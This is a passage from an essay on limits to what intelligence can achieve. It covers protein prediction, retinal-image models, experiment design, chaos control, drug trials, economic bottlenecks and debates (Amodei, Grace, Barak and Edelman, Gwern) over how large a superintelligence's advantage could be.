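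The programs do worse on proteins unlike those they were trained on. For one CASP target, a shortened piece of a virus protein, most programs predicted that one end would form a long helix, but it had folded back against the rest of the piece. In another target, a loop takes its shape from the protein it binds to, so a program given only the loop's own chain would lack some of the information it needs.

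Two reviews from 2026 list further problems. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* reports that the programs tend to predict one stable shape even for proteins that switch between several. For the enzyme adenylate kinase, AlphaFold predicts the closed shape and misses the open one, which the enzyme also needs to work. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists the effects of metal ions, drug-like molecules and chemical changes made to the protein after the cell builds it as other problems. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports that predictions for antibodies bound to their targets were accurate in some cases and poor in others.

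Some of the remaining error may also come from the measurements. Yuan and colleagues found that predictions agreed less well with lower-quality experimental structures.

### Sex from photographs of the retina

Scientists already had good reason to think that a protein's sequence largely determines its shape. But eye specialists didn't know that photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, contain information about a person's sex. They had been examining retinas since the mid-1800s without learning to tell a man's from a woman's.

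In 2018, Poplin and colleagues published a model that could predict a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. Their 2017 preprint, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, reports that the model was trained on data from 284,335 patients and achieved an *AUC* of 0.97. This means that, given one photograph from a woman and one from a man, the model rated the woman's as more likely to be female 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The preprint describes sex and several other traits as "not previously thought to be present or quantifiable" in such images.

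In June 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues wrote in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Replications followed in 2021. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.93 with a tool that requires no programming. On photographs from a London eye hospital, their model was right 85 percent of the time when the centre of the retina was healthy and 69 percent when it was diseased. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.80 on photographs from a varied group of patients in Switzerland.

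The signal is therefore real, though its strength depends on the patients and the images. Korot and colleagues set aside 714 photographs that specialists considered too poor to grade, and their model still identified the patient's sex correctly in 77 percent of them.

Researchers have since found some differences that people can see. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that in women the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, tends to be more oval, and one artery runs closer to the centre of vision. A formula that predicts sex from such features reached an AUC of 0.78. It learned from only 111 images, against 173,819 for Korot's model, so the difference in their performance may partly reflect the amount of data. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still said that the specific features the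 deep-learning models use were elusive.

The comparison with specialists isn't quite fair, because doctors already know the patient's sex and never had a reason to learn the task. To find out how much of the machine's lead would remain over trained people, someone would have to give specialists thousands of photographs and tell them each time whether they were right. Practice can make people notice surprising things. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* mentions Trevor Rainbolt, who correctly placed a photograph of plain blue sky in Indonesia, although a video of his successes can't show how often he is wrong.

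### Regularities that people can't grasp

Noah Smith, who suggested that human thinking may be near its ceiling in some areas, also conjectures that machines could go far beyond people in others. He thinks many systems may follow what he calls "cloud laws", regularities that are too diffuse for any person to intuit or explain but that a machine could learn and use.

His main example is language. Linguists and computer scientists looked for its principles for decades with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone being able to state the rules they follow. He suggests that economies, politics, plasmas and turbulent air could be similar. If so, he argues, Chollet is wrong that people with good tools can get most of the machines' advantages. People in a team can share only what they can grasp and put into words, so a larger team wouldn't help with a pattern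 that none of its members can grasp.

In terms of epiplexity, a short program can predict a system with a simple law, while no program can predict pure noise without a large error. Predicting Smith's regularities with a small error would take a long program. This suggests a two-step test. The first step is to check whether a large model predicts new cases much better than the best simple model and the best experts when all have the same inputs. If it does, there is a regularity. The second step is to try to turn the model into a short rule that people can apply. If this loses most of the gain, the regularity is diffuse.

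The retinal model nearly passes both steps, falling short only in the unequal amounts of training data and the lack of trained experts. Models of social life have so far done badly on the first step. In the Fragile Families Challenge, elaborate models barely beat a simple one, perhaps because there were too few families to reveal a very diffuse pattern. But newer kinds of model had no advantage on the Dutch registers, which are far larger.

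Predicting a system well doesn't guarantee being able to control it, which Smith also hopes for. A model might learn that people carry umbrellas on wet days, but handing out umbrellas won't bring rain. To test for control, researchers would have to let the model choose actions, such as the magnet settings in a fusion experiment, and compare the outcomes with those from the best existing methods. They should also name the systems they will test in advance, because with enough systems to choose from, someone could always find a few successes afterwards.

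### Holding the inputs fixed

Improving a model without changing its inputs can show that its earlier error was above the data limit. Xu and colleagues prove the principle behind this test, that adding to the predictors a reasoner can use never raises the lowest achievable error.

Suppose five generations of a model make errors in 10, 8, 7, 6.5 and 6.25 percent of cases. The first four were clearly not at the data limit, since later generations made fewer errors. Each gain is half the one before, so the trend suggests that the error rate for this line of models will level off at 6 percent. If a different kind of model then has an error rate of 4 percent, the 6 percent was a limit of the method.

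A higher score shows that an earlier model missed something in its data only if the new model uses the same data. Munk and colleagues raised their AUC from 0.80 to 0.90 by replacing photographs with three-dimensional scans of the retina. The scans may contain more information, so the gain doesn't show that the model for photographs had missed anything. The organisers of CASP16 tried to separate the effect of better inputs from that of better models by asking contestants for an extra prediction based on a standard set of related proteins. Yuan and colleagues could learn little from this because too few groups took part and the design had too many flaws.

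If the error stops falling, the cause may be a limit in the data or a weakness that all the models share. Pseudorandom strings are the extreme case. Every fast model, of any generation, predicts the next bit correctly about half the time. Yet a reasoner with unlimited computing power could try every seed, find the one that fits the string so far, and predict the rest perfectly. Similarly, specialists made no progress in telling a person's sex from the retina for over 150 years, so anyone judging by their performance might have wrongly concluded that the retina carries no sign of it.

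A flat error rate is better evidence when researchers know which patterns their models can detect. They can test this by adding an artificial pattern of known strength to copies of the data. In the network of a million people, for example, they could plant groups of various sizes and run the same search on each copy. If the search always finds planted groups of 700 but never groups of 300, then finding none in the original network is good evidence that it has no group of 700, but no evidence about groups of 300.

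## Whether the limit can be moved by experiment or by changing the problem

An error rate may stop falling because nobody has collected the data that would lower it. Someone who can run experiments can collect more data, and choosing the right experiments can save a lot of work.

Suppose an engineer wants to know the pressure at which a type of valve opens. She knows it is between 0 and 1,000 units, and she can test whether a valve opens at any pressure she picks. If she starts at 500 and always tests the middle of the remaining range, ten tests narrow the range to less than one unit, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If she picks pressures at random, n tests leave an average range of about 2,000/n units, so she needs about 2,000 tests to bring the average down to one unit. Testing every whole number between 0 and 1,000 would take 999 tests.

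Nobody, however intelligent, can guarantee a range this narrow with fewer than ten tests. Nine tests can distinguish at most 2⁹ = 512 ranges, by the same counting argument as for the exam papers. So there is also a ceiling on how well anyone can choose experiments, and anyone who knows the halving method has reached it on this task. A more intelligent experimenter would have an advantage only where the best next test is hard to work out.

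### When good choices save less

In the halving method, the engineer must see each result before choosing the next pressure, so at a week per test it takes ten weeks. With 999 identical valves, the engineer could test every pressure at once and finish in one week. With 31 valves, each round cuts the range into 32 parts, so two rounds are enough (32² = 1,024), which takes 62 tests and two weeks. Extra equipment can eliminate most of the waiting, but it can't bring the total below the one week that a single test takes.

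Noise also reduces the advantage. Suppose valves of the same type typically open 50 units above or below their average, and each test uses a new valve. To find the average with a standard error of one unit, the engineer needs about 4,000 tests at pressures close to the average, or about 28,000 at random pressures. Choosing well now reduces the number of tests by a factor of seven, compared with a factor of 200 before. With a gauge showing the exact pressure at which each valve opened, she would need 50² = 2,500 valves and would have no pressures to choose.

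Some experiments can't be run or repeated. Astronomers can't set off a supernova in our galaxy, and historians can't rerun 1914 without the assassination in Sarajevo. They can choose which records to study, but the records may not contain the answer. Choosing tests well also doesn't help when a failed test gives no hint about what to try next, as when guessing an AES key.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

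Sometimes people can change the task so that they no longer need the prediction. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled a talk at Princeton around 1950 in which the mathematician John von Neumann discussed using computers for meteorology. *Unstable Quotes*, from Today in Science History, gives Dyson's summary of von Neumann's hopes: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Small disturbances have large effects in an unstable system, so small deliberate pushes should too.

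Dyson thought this was a mistake. He argued that pushing a chaotic system only moves it from one chaotic path to another (recounted in Dubé and Després, *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, 1999). But in 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a way to control chaos with small pushes, and experiments soon confirmed that it works.

One example is the chaotic rule that multiplies a number by one minus itself and then by four. A number that starts at exactly 0.75 stays there, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. But errors near that value roughly double at each step, so 0.74 leads to about 0.77. A controller can correct these errors by adjusting the multiplier slightly. When the number is 0.74, lowering the multiplier from 4 to 3.893 gives 3.893 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.749. The next adjustment is about a tenth as large, and the controller can hold the sequence near 0.75 for as long as it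 keeps measuring.

If the controller can change the multiplier by no more than about 3 percent, it has to wait until the sequence comes within 0.01 of 0.75 on its own. This happens about once every 70 steps on average. Chaos helps because the sequence keeps returning close to every value in its range.

The controller can work without predicting the sequence twelve steps ahead if it has information about how the rule behaves near the target, a measurement of the current number taken before the error has grown much, and something to adjust. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) reviews several other methods that force chaotic systems to behave in a chosen way.

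Engineers use the same principle in aircraft that are unstable but not chaotic. The Grumman X-29, an experimental jet that first flew in 1984, was too unstable for any pilot to fly unaided. Its computers corrected its flight up to 40 times a second, so errors had little time to grow.

Nobody has gained this kind of control over the weather, and *Deducing Weather* describes von Neumann's ambition to do so as thwarted. Caprara and Vulpiani (2016), in *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics*, say he was wrong because he did not know about deterministic chaos. But chaos alone can't explain the failure, since the 1990 method works on chaotic systems. A controller for the atmosphere would have to measure and correct an enormous number of growing disturbances at once.

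Nobody can influence the Sun to control a solar eruption, but power companies can fit devices that block the currents a solar storm would drive through their grids. They then don't need to predict the eruption precisely or prevent it.

### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers how much millions of copies of an AI could speed things up if each were smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and worked 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doubts that such an AI would transform the world within days, but he also doubts that social obstacles or a lack of data would leave it with little to add. He lists five factors that could limit what it achieves.

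| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed | Experiments in a dish that replace those on live animals |
| Need for data | Physicists have too little data to choose between theories | A bigger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies orbiting one another chaotically | In biology, tools that measure or alter one thing precisely |
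| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | A better trial system |
| Physical laws | Nothing can travel faster than light | Nothing |

A lack of data limits what an intelligence can infer, and chaos limits how far ahead it can predict. The speed of the outside world and human constraints, by contrast, mostly affect how long it takes to raise a ceiling, so how much they matter depends on the deadline. Amodei expects intelligence to run into these limits at first and then gradually find ways around most of them.

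For biology, he guesses that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time but very sceptical of 100 years in a single year, although both require progress at least 100 times as fast as today's. His reason is that experiments impose a delay that parallel work cannot remove. Suppose, for illustration, that the delay is four years and AI then adds 200 years of progress every year. A hundred years of progress would take 4.5 years, and a thousand would take nine.

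Amodei bases his estimate on the history of discoveries. He thinks roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. He also thinks people could have made many of them years earlier. His main example is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool about 25 years after it became known.

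The CRISPR example is weaker than he suggests. Researchers first noticed the repeated stretches of DNA in 1987, but they did not show experimentally that the system protects bacteria from viruses until 2007. The editing tool followed in 2012. Much of those 25 years therefore went into finding out what the system does, which took laboratory work as well as insight. A smarter scientist might still have chosen the right experiments much sooner.

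In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei published by Asimov Press, McCarty argues that many of biology's bottlenecks are physical. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but has not fallen since 2020.

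But changing the organism can also move a physical limit. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes under good conditions, so growing a billion cells from one takes about ten hours (30 doublings). McCarty points to a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes, which would cut the time to under five hours. Human cells divide about once a day and would need a month.

In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter thinks Amodei gives the bottlenecks too much weight. The commenter asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way around them, when AI would put far more thought into each one than our whole civilisation has put into any topic. This is a fair objection to treating today's delays as permanent, but it doesn't show that ways around them exist or that they could be found without slow experiments.

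Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay about AI's risks, repeats that the speed at which the physical world responds may limit powerful AI. He also writes that AI is already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models. These statements are compatible because many software experiments don't have to wait for physical processes such as cell growth.

### Whether skills need practice in the real world

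AI systems also need data to learn skills, and writers disagree about whether better learning methods could make up for a shortage of data. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI can't become good at most things without practising them in the real world. If so, a system that improves itself inside a data center won't quickly become superhuman at everything.

According to Reed, AI companies lack the data for most skills because people have written about those skills without recording the steps. The internet has plenty of advice on raising money for a company, but few complete records of people doing it. Programming is an exception because the work itself is text. For most other tasks, he says, training a language model is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

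Reed doesn't think better sample efficiency would solve this. A learner that needs only a thousandth of the usual data still learns nothing if it has none. He also doubts that simulations could fill the gap. Researchers inside a data center would have to judge progress by tests, and AI can improve at a test without improving at the job. He cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-Bench, a programming test. In business, it may also be impossible to know what customers will buy until someone offers it to them.

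*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, takes the opposite view. It agrees that today's AI needs far more data than people do and that a trained network often fails outside its training, but argues that learning algorithms carry over to new tasks much better than the networks they produce. The algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn either chess or Go, though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, and people now use it to learn string theory.

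Forethought therefore expects AIs doing AI research to find an algorithm that learns from as little data as a person does, or less. For each job, 1,000 people could then record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would provide more than 300 years of experience. Some companies might refuse to share their data, but Forethought thinks exclusive use of the resulting AI could persuade many of them. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year.

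Forethought and Reed both accept that AI will need some real-world data, but they disagree about whether developers can recognise a good learning algorithm before they have much of it. Forethought assumes that an algorithm that learns quickly on many digital tasks and a few real-world ones will also learn quickly on the rest. Reed doubts that anyone could compare learning algorithms without testing them on a realistic set of problems.

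Forethought's examples support this assumption only partly. The Transformer, a network design that developers first used for text, can also learn from images. But early image versions needed very large collections of pictures to beat older designs, so the ability to learn transferred to images without any gain in sample efficiency. Human learning is a better example, because people learn unfamiliar skills from little data. It shows that such an algorithm is possible, but not that developers could find one using mostly digital tasks.

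Also, all 300 years of recordings would come from the same four months, so they couldn't show how a decision turned out five years later. This matters much more for running a company or planning a forest than for bookkeeping, where mistakes usually show up quickly. Older records could help, but Reed argues that they often leave out the steps.

### How much data machines need compared with people

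A child hears fewer than about 100 million words by age 13. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a 2025 language model, on about 36 trillion tokens, more than 200,000 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the model also learned law, chemistry and more than a hundred languages.

The BabyLM Challenge makes the comparison between language models and children fairer by limiting models to 100 million words of training text. In 2024 its best model picked the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86 percent of the time, compared with roughly 89 percent for individual people on the same kind of test. On questions about everyday facts, such as how objects behave, it scored only about 58 percent, where guessing would score 50. Children also learn these facts by seeing and touching things, so part of the difference may come from the type of data.

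Machines have done better in simple video games. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero learned 26 Atari games from about two hours of play each. Its median score was slightly above that of a human tester who had practised for about two hours. A program from 2015 had needed about 500 times as much play to reach a similar level. Better algorithms can therefore greatly reduce the data needed, at least where the game provides a score and mistakes do no harm.

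Reed thinks most of the improvement in language models' efficiency came from better data, and Forethought says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has risen. Forethought adds, however, that a trained model can learn from examples in its instructions much more efficiently than it learned in training. Whether that counts as fast learning depends on whether the original training is treated as experience or, in Chollet's terms, as part of the model's priors. People also have priors, from evolution, and nobody knows how to convert those into an equivalent number of words.

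*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, objects both to dismissing neural networks because they need more data than humans and to imagining a superintelligence that can infer almost anything from almost nothing. The measurements don't support either extreme. With the same amount of data as people, machines can match them on some skills but fall far behind on others.

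### Computational chemistry and the laboratory

Experimental science is a good test of these arguments because it requires both thought and slow physical work. In a 2023 essay on the limits of computational science, titotal argues that a superintelligence would still need experiments. His main example is the *band gap*, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through a material. Calculating it exactly runs into the same computation limit as Naam's chemistry example.

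The fast approximate methods that chemists commonly use can be badly wrong. They put silicon's band gap at about half its real value, and they can even predict that germanium, the semiconductor in the first transistors, is a metal. Better methods take much more computing power.

Someone who already has a sample, though, can measure the band gap by finding the lowest energy of light that the material absorbs strongly. This avoids the computation limit because she doesn't have to solve the equations. Measurement doesn't help with materials that nobody has made, so a chemist with a million candidates still has to use rough calculations to decide which ones to make. An AI with better approximations could waste fewer samples, even if it could never do the exact calculation.

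An automated laboratory can then test many candidates at once. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way of making proteins outside living cells. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and the cost of producing the protein fell by 40 percent. GPT-5 beat the best earlier result after three rounds, which took two months.

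That is about three weeks per round. A language model can propose a set of mixtures in minutes or hours, so thinking faster would have saved very little time. Testing thousands of mixtures in each round saved much more. The experiment used one protein, and people still had to prepare some of the materials. It also compared GPT-5's mixtures with an earlier published one, not with the choices of scientists using the same robots, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5's judgement and how much from the number of tests.

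Robots can also miss problems that a person would notice. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why a project kept failing. The cause was a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. Rodriques thinks people will stay involved in such work until robots can spot things like an unexpected oily film in a dish.

### Designing a drug and testing it

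In drug development, it is fairly clear how much time goes into design and how much into testing. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating a fatal lung disease and to design a molecule, rentosertib, that acts on that target. The company says this took about 18 months, compared with three or four years for a typical programme. It had chosen the molecule by early 2021 but did not publish results from its first trial of whether the drug works until June 2025.

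That trial involved 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. By the end, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 ml more air than at the start, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 ml less. This is encouraging, but with so few patients the margins of error are wide, and the drug still needed larger and longer trials.

Suppose designing a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. An AI that did the design work instantly would cut the total from 12 years to eight. It might save more by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so companies test about ten for each one that succeeds. If two in ten succeeded, they would need to test only about five.

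The evidence for such an improvement is mixed. In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues found that AI-discovered drugs had passed the first stage of trials, which mainly checks safety, 80 to 90 percent of the time, which is better than usual. They had passed the second stage, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 percent of the time, close to the historical average. Only about ten drugs had finished that stage, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower.

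A more effective drug would also be easier to test. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. For a common type of trial with two equal groups and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect,

patients per group ≈ 16 × (typical variation between patients ÷ average effect)²

Each group needs about 400 patients if the effect is one-fifth of the variation, but only 16 if the effect is as large as the variation. Regulators would still want more than 16 to check for rare side effects.

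Using fewer patients doesn't shorten a trial if researchers still have to wait for the disease to develop. Directly testing whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's for ten years takes ten years. Researchers could finish sooner if they had an early sign, perhaps in the blood, that reliably predicted who would get the disease. Amodei wants such signs for ageing, so that researchers can quickly tell whether a treatment works. But to confirm that a sign is reliable, researchers have to compare it with people's later health, so they must either wait for the outcomes or find samples stored years ago from people whose outcomes are now known.

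## What limits on single tasks imply for a superintelligence

Suppose a machine is no better than people at 80 out of 100 tasks and does the other 20 ten times as fast. If a job consists of doing all 100 tasks in sequence, and each takes a person the same time, the machine finishes the job in 82 percent of the time a person needs. But if those 20 tasks decide which of two firms wins a market, the firm that owns the machine may get the whole market. The machine's effect therefore depends on how the tasks combine as well as on the ceiling of each task.

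In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction), Grace (2022) argues that AI can vastly surpass people only where there is enough room for improvement. She expects little room where people already perform almost perfectly, where further improvement soon becomes intractable, and where people already get most of the value. Her example of the last case is the fork. If today's forks are 95 percent as good as forks can be, a perfect one would be only about 5 percent better, however quickly a machine designed it.

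She expects much more room for improvement in tasks limited by thinking time, in tasks people do with clumsy methods (such as mental arithmetic), and in contests. In a contest, getting better remains useful as long as the opponent is also improving. But if both sides get the same AI, neither gains an advantage, for example when AI prosecutors face equally brilliant AI defence lawyers.

Grace herself guesses that there is a lot of headroom, though she doesn't think this is obvious. She argues that nobody has shown how much there is in the areas that would matter for taking power. That is a reason to be unsure how large a superintelligence's advantage would be, but it doesn't show that the advantage would be small.

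### Long-term strategy

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, think extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer, because forecast errors grow with time. Eventually the best analyst does no better than a simple rule of thumb, and beyond that point extra intelligence adds nothing. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and doubt that the first would have much of an advantage.

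Their evidence includes Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests, which are graded from 1 to 9. Doctors averaged 7.4, while chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1 percent. People in that group would score 9.

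The scores show that companies choose leaders for qualities besides intelligence. They are weak evidence about machines, because they cover only the human range and don't show how a given executive would have done with a higher score. They are also some evidence that intelligence matters, since the average rose with the size of the firm, from 5.8 for chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.2 for those of middle-sized firms.

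A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objects that an AI needs only one area where elaborate long-term strategy gives it an advantage, while they have to show no such area exists. Their argument is about what is typical, so it can't rule out exceptions.

### People equipped with AI

The firm with AI engineers and a human boss illustrates how the human baseline rises as people gain better tools. Grace notes that an AI artist would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who could use AI tools. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people have always gained their abilities from tools and knowledge. Modern humans, who can change the planet's climate, are "superintelligent" compared with their prehistoric ancestors, although their brains are much the same.

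How well people equipped with AI can keep up with AI acting alone depends on what the people still contribute. In chess, teams of a human and a program consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but by 2018, according to Gwern, the human added nothing. People may therefore keep up only by leaving more and more of the judgement to the AI.

Grace expects AI agents to have their clearest advantage in brief, fast tasks and rapidly changing situations, compared with people who use tools. But when someone is making a single large decision, the minute it takes to consult a tool hardly matters.

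### When output needs every input

Suppose a project takes ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one spent running tests. If the thinking takes no time at all, the project takes one year. It runs ten times faster and no more, however intelligent the machine is. In general,

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time left unchanged + share made faster ÷ how many times faster)

If thinking is 50 times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/50), or about 8.5. Making thinking infinitely fast would save only about nine more weeks.

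The tenfold limit on the speed-up assumes that better thinking does not reduce the testing needed. If the AI chose its tests well enough to need only half as many, testing would take six months and the speed-up would be twentyfold. The calculation also covers only one project, and a company with enough laboratories could run a hundred at once.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply a related idea to the whole economy. They divide production into a physical part and an intelligence part, which covers anything people can do remotely. A school, for example, needs good teaching materials, which AI could improve, but it also needs a classroom with a teacher in it. If physical production stays fixed, each addition of intelligence raises output by less than the last, and output levels off, which they call *intelligence saturation*.

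How soon output levels off depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Giving the two parts equal weight for illustration, the standard formula is

output = (½ × physicalʳ + ½ × intelligenceʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

If both inputs start at 1, output also starts at 1. The table shows what happens when intelligence grows and physical production does not.

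| Elasticity | Output with 1,000 times the intelligence | Output with unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 2 | 266 | No limit |

If the elasticity is below 1, output levels off, but the ceiling could be twice today's output or 500 times it. We therefore learn little from the claim that intelligence saturates unless we also know the elasticity. Kording and Marinescu take their value from research on labour and capital in manufacturing, where US estimates run from about 0.5 to 0.7. Nobody has shown that the same value holds between physical production and intelligence.

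Physical production could also grow. Kording and Marinescu expect robots to improve much more slowly than software, which is plausible, but AI that designs and operates robots and factories would gradually raise the limit. They also note that new technology can turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would make the two inputs easier to substitute for each other. Their model gives more support to the view that growth would be gradual than to the view that AI would make little difference.

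### When small edges decide

Gwern disputes the premises that a slightly better solution earns only a slightly better reward and that slightly better rewards have only small long-term consequences. Both premises fail in contests. A horse that is a fraction of a second faster wins the race. A shipping company with a 3 percent profit margin raises its profit by almost half if it cuts its costs by 1.5 percent.

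Repetition makes a small edge more reliable. Suppose one side has a 55 percent chance of winning each independent round of a contest. It wins a majority of 101 rounds about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 rounds about 99.9 percent of the time. A small edge can also grow by compounding. If two investors start with the same sum, the one who earns 8 percent a year has 59 percent more after 50 years than the one who earns 7 percent.

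Small improvements in reliability also make a large difference to tasks with many steps. A worker who gets each step right 99 percent of the time will get all the steps of a 100-step task right only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A worker who gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time will do so 90 percent of the time. Someone who tested the two workers on single steps would hardly notice a difference, but the second finishes the whole task about two and a half times as often. With 1,000 steps, the first worker would almost never finish, while the second would finish 37 percent of the time.

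This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that one failure ruins the whole task. In many real tasks, people can notice and repair mistakes. If the worker who errs 1 percent of the time has a colleague who catches nine mistakes in ten, the team is as reliable as the worker who errs 0.1 percent of the time. Checklists and inspections also catch mistakes, which reduces the advantage of a more reliable mind.

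Barak and Edelman use the same kind of calculation to argue that AI will have trouble learning long-term strategy. If a system gets a reward only at the end, and every step can lead to a dead end, the chance of ever seeing a reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, a 100-step task succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, so the system has almost nothing to learn from. At 99 percent, the task succeeds more than one time in three. The obstacle therefore shrinks quickly as the system gets better at single steps.

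Which of these calculations applies depends on what a better performance is for. The bottleneck calculation applies when someone wants more of a product that needs every input, such as cars or vaccines. The calculations about edges apply when the result depends on being ahead of a rival, or when a single failure ruins a long effort.

A task's minimum duration can limit how much society gains from AI while still letting one competitor gain a large advantage. Suppose two companies race to patent a battery, and each must run a year of tests. AI cuts one company's time from ten years to one, and the tests rule out anything faster. Society therefore gets the battery at most nine years sooner, but the company with AI wins the race easily unless its rival has similar AI.

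Gwern also offers evolution as evidence that intelligence can have enormous consequences despite diminishing returns. By his figures, a human has 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans, unlike cats, have remade the planet. The comparison is less decisive than it looks because humans also have language and thousands of years of shared knowledge, without which, as Grace remarks, they are much like other animals.

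### How close experts are to the limits

The case for a small advantage also assumes people are near the ceiling on the tasks that matter. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. He cites research by the psychologist Gary Klein suggesting that when people imagine how a situation will develop, they use only about three causes and six steps. An AI with a larger working memory could track many more and revise its model when a forecast failed.

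Good forecasters already seem to benefit from considering more possibilities. When judging whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production in 2014, one superforecaster weighed several factors and wrote that the question "felt no-ish, 80%". Sotala takes this as a sign that even superforecasters combine factors by feel, without working out how they affect one another. A program could work out these interactions explicitly.

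But accounting for more causes doesn't always improve forecasts. In the Fragile Families Challenge, models with thousands of variables barely beat one with four. Sotala describes one way people might fall short of the ceiling, and testing it requires measurements on each task.

He also reports a list by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts perform badly. The difference may come from feedback as well as from how predictable the subject is. Weather forecasters face the same kind of problem every day and quickly learn whether they were right. Without such feedback, experts may do badly even when the data contain a better answer. An AI trained on the outcomes of a million parole decisions would get far more feedback than any officer does, so bad expert performance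 alone is not evidence of a low ceiling.

Towell criticizes Chollet's comparison of intelligence to a ball that is already nearly round, but he accepts that people come close to the limit in sample efficiency. He bases this partly on ARC, Chollet's set of puzzles with few examples, on which people scored about 85 percent and AI systems did much worse. This evidence is out of date, because by July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation had verified scores of at least 97.5 percent for two AI models on the original version of the test.

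His main objection is that intelligence has many dimensions, and that evolution made people good only at those our ancestors needed. He cites the *No Free Lunch theorem*, which states that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The theorem does little to support his objection, because it counts every possible problem as equally likely, including ones with no pattern. A method could still be close to the best possible for all the problems our world contains.

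Towell's point about working memory is stronger. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, and he argues that they miss patterns that appear only when someone considers hundreds together. Such patterns can exist. Suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of eight switches is up, and the switches are set at random. Anyone who looks at only seven switches, no matter which, learns nothing about the lamp. Writing down all the settings doesn't by itself reveal the rule, and with 500 switches there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ sets of seven to examine.

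But people can write programs to look for such patterns, as they did with his own example, AlphaFold. Chollet could reply that biologists using AlphaFold are people with a good tool. Towell answers that they get its predictions without being able to follow its reasoning. This is harmless for proteins, because a laboratory can check the shape. It would be a much bigger problem if an AI recommended a ten-year strategy for a country and nobody could judge it until the ten years were over.

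Barak and Edelman are more optimistic because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. It took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can now learn it. Barak and Edelman also doubt that a sensible board would trust an AI's unexplained strategy. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many useful plans have explanations short enough for people to check, which nobody has measured.

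### Copies and data handling

Suppose Chollet is right, and no machine ever thinks much better than the best people. Smith argues in Noahpinion that AI could still greatly raise productivity, because people can build more of it and it can handle far more data than they can.

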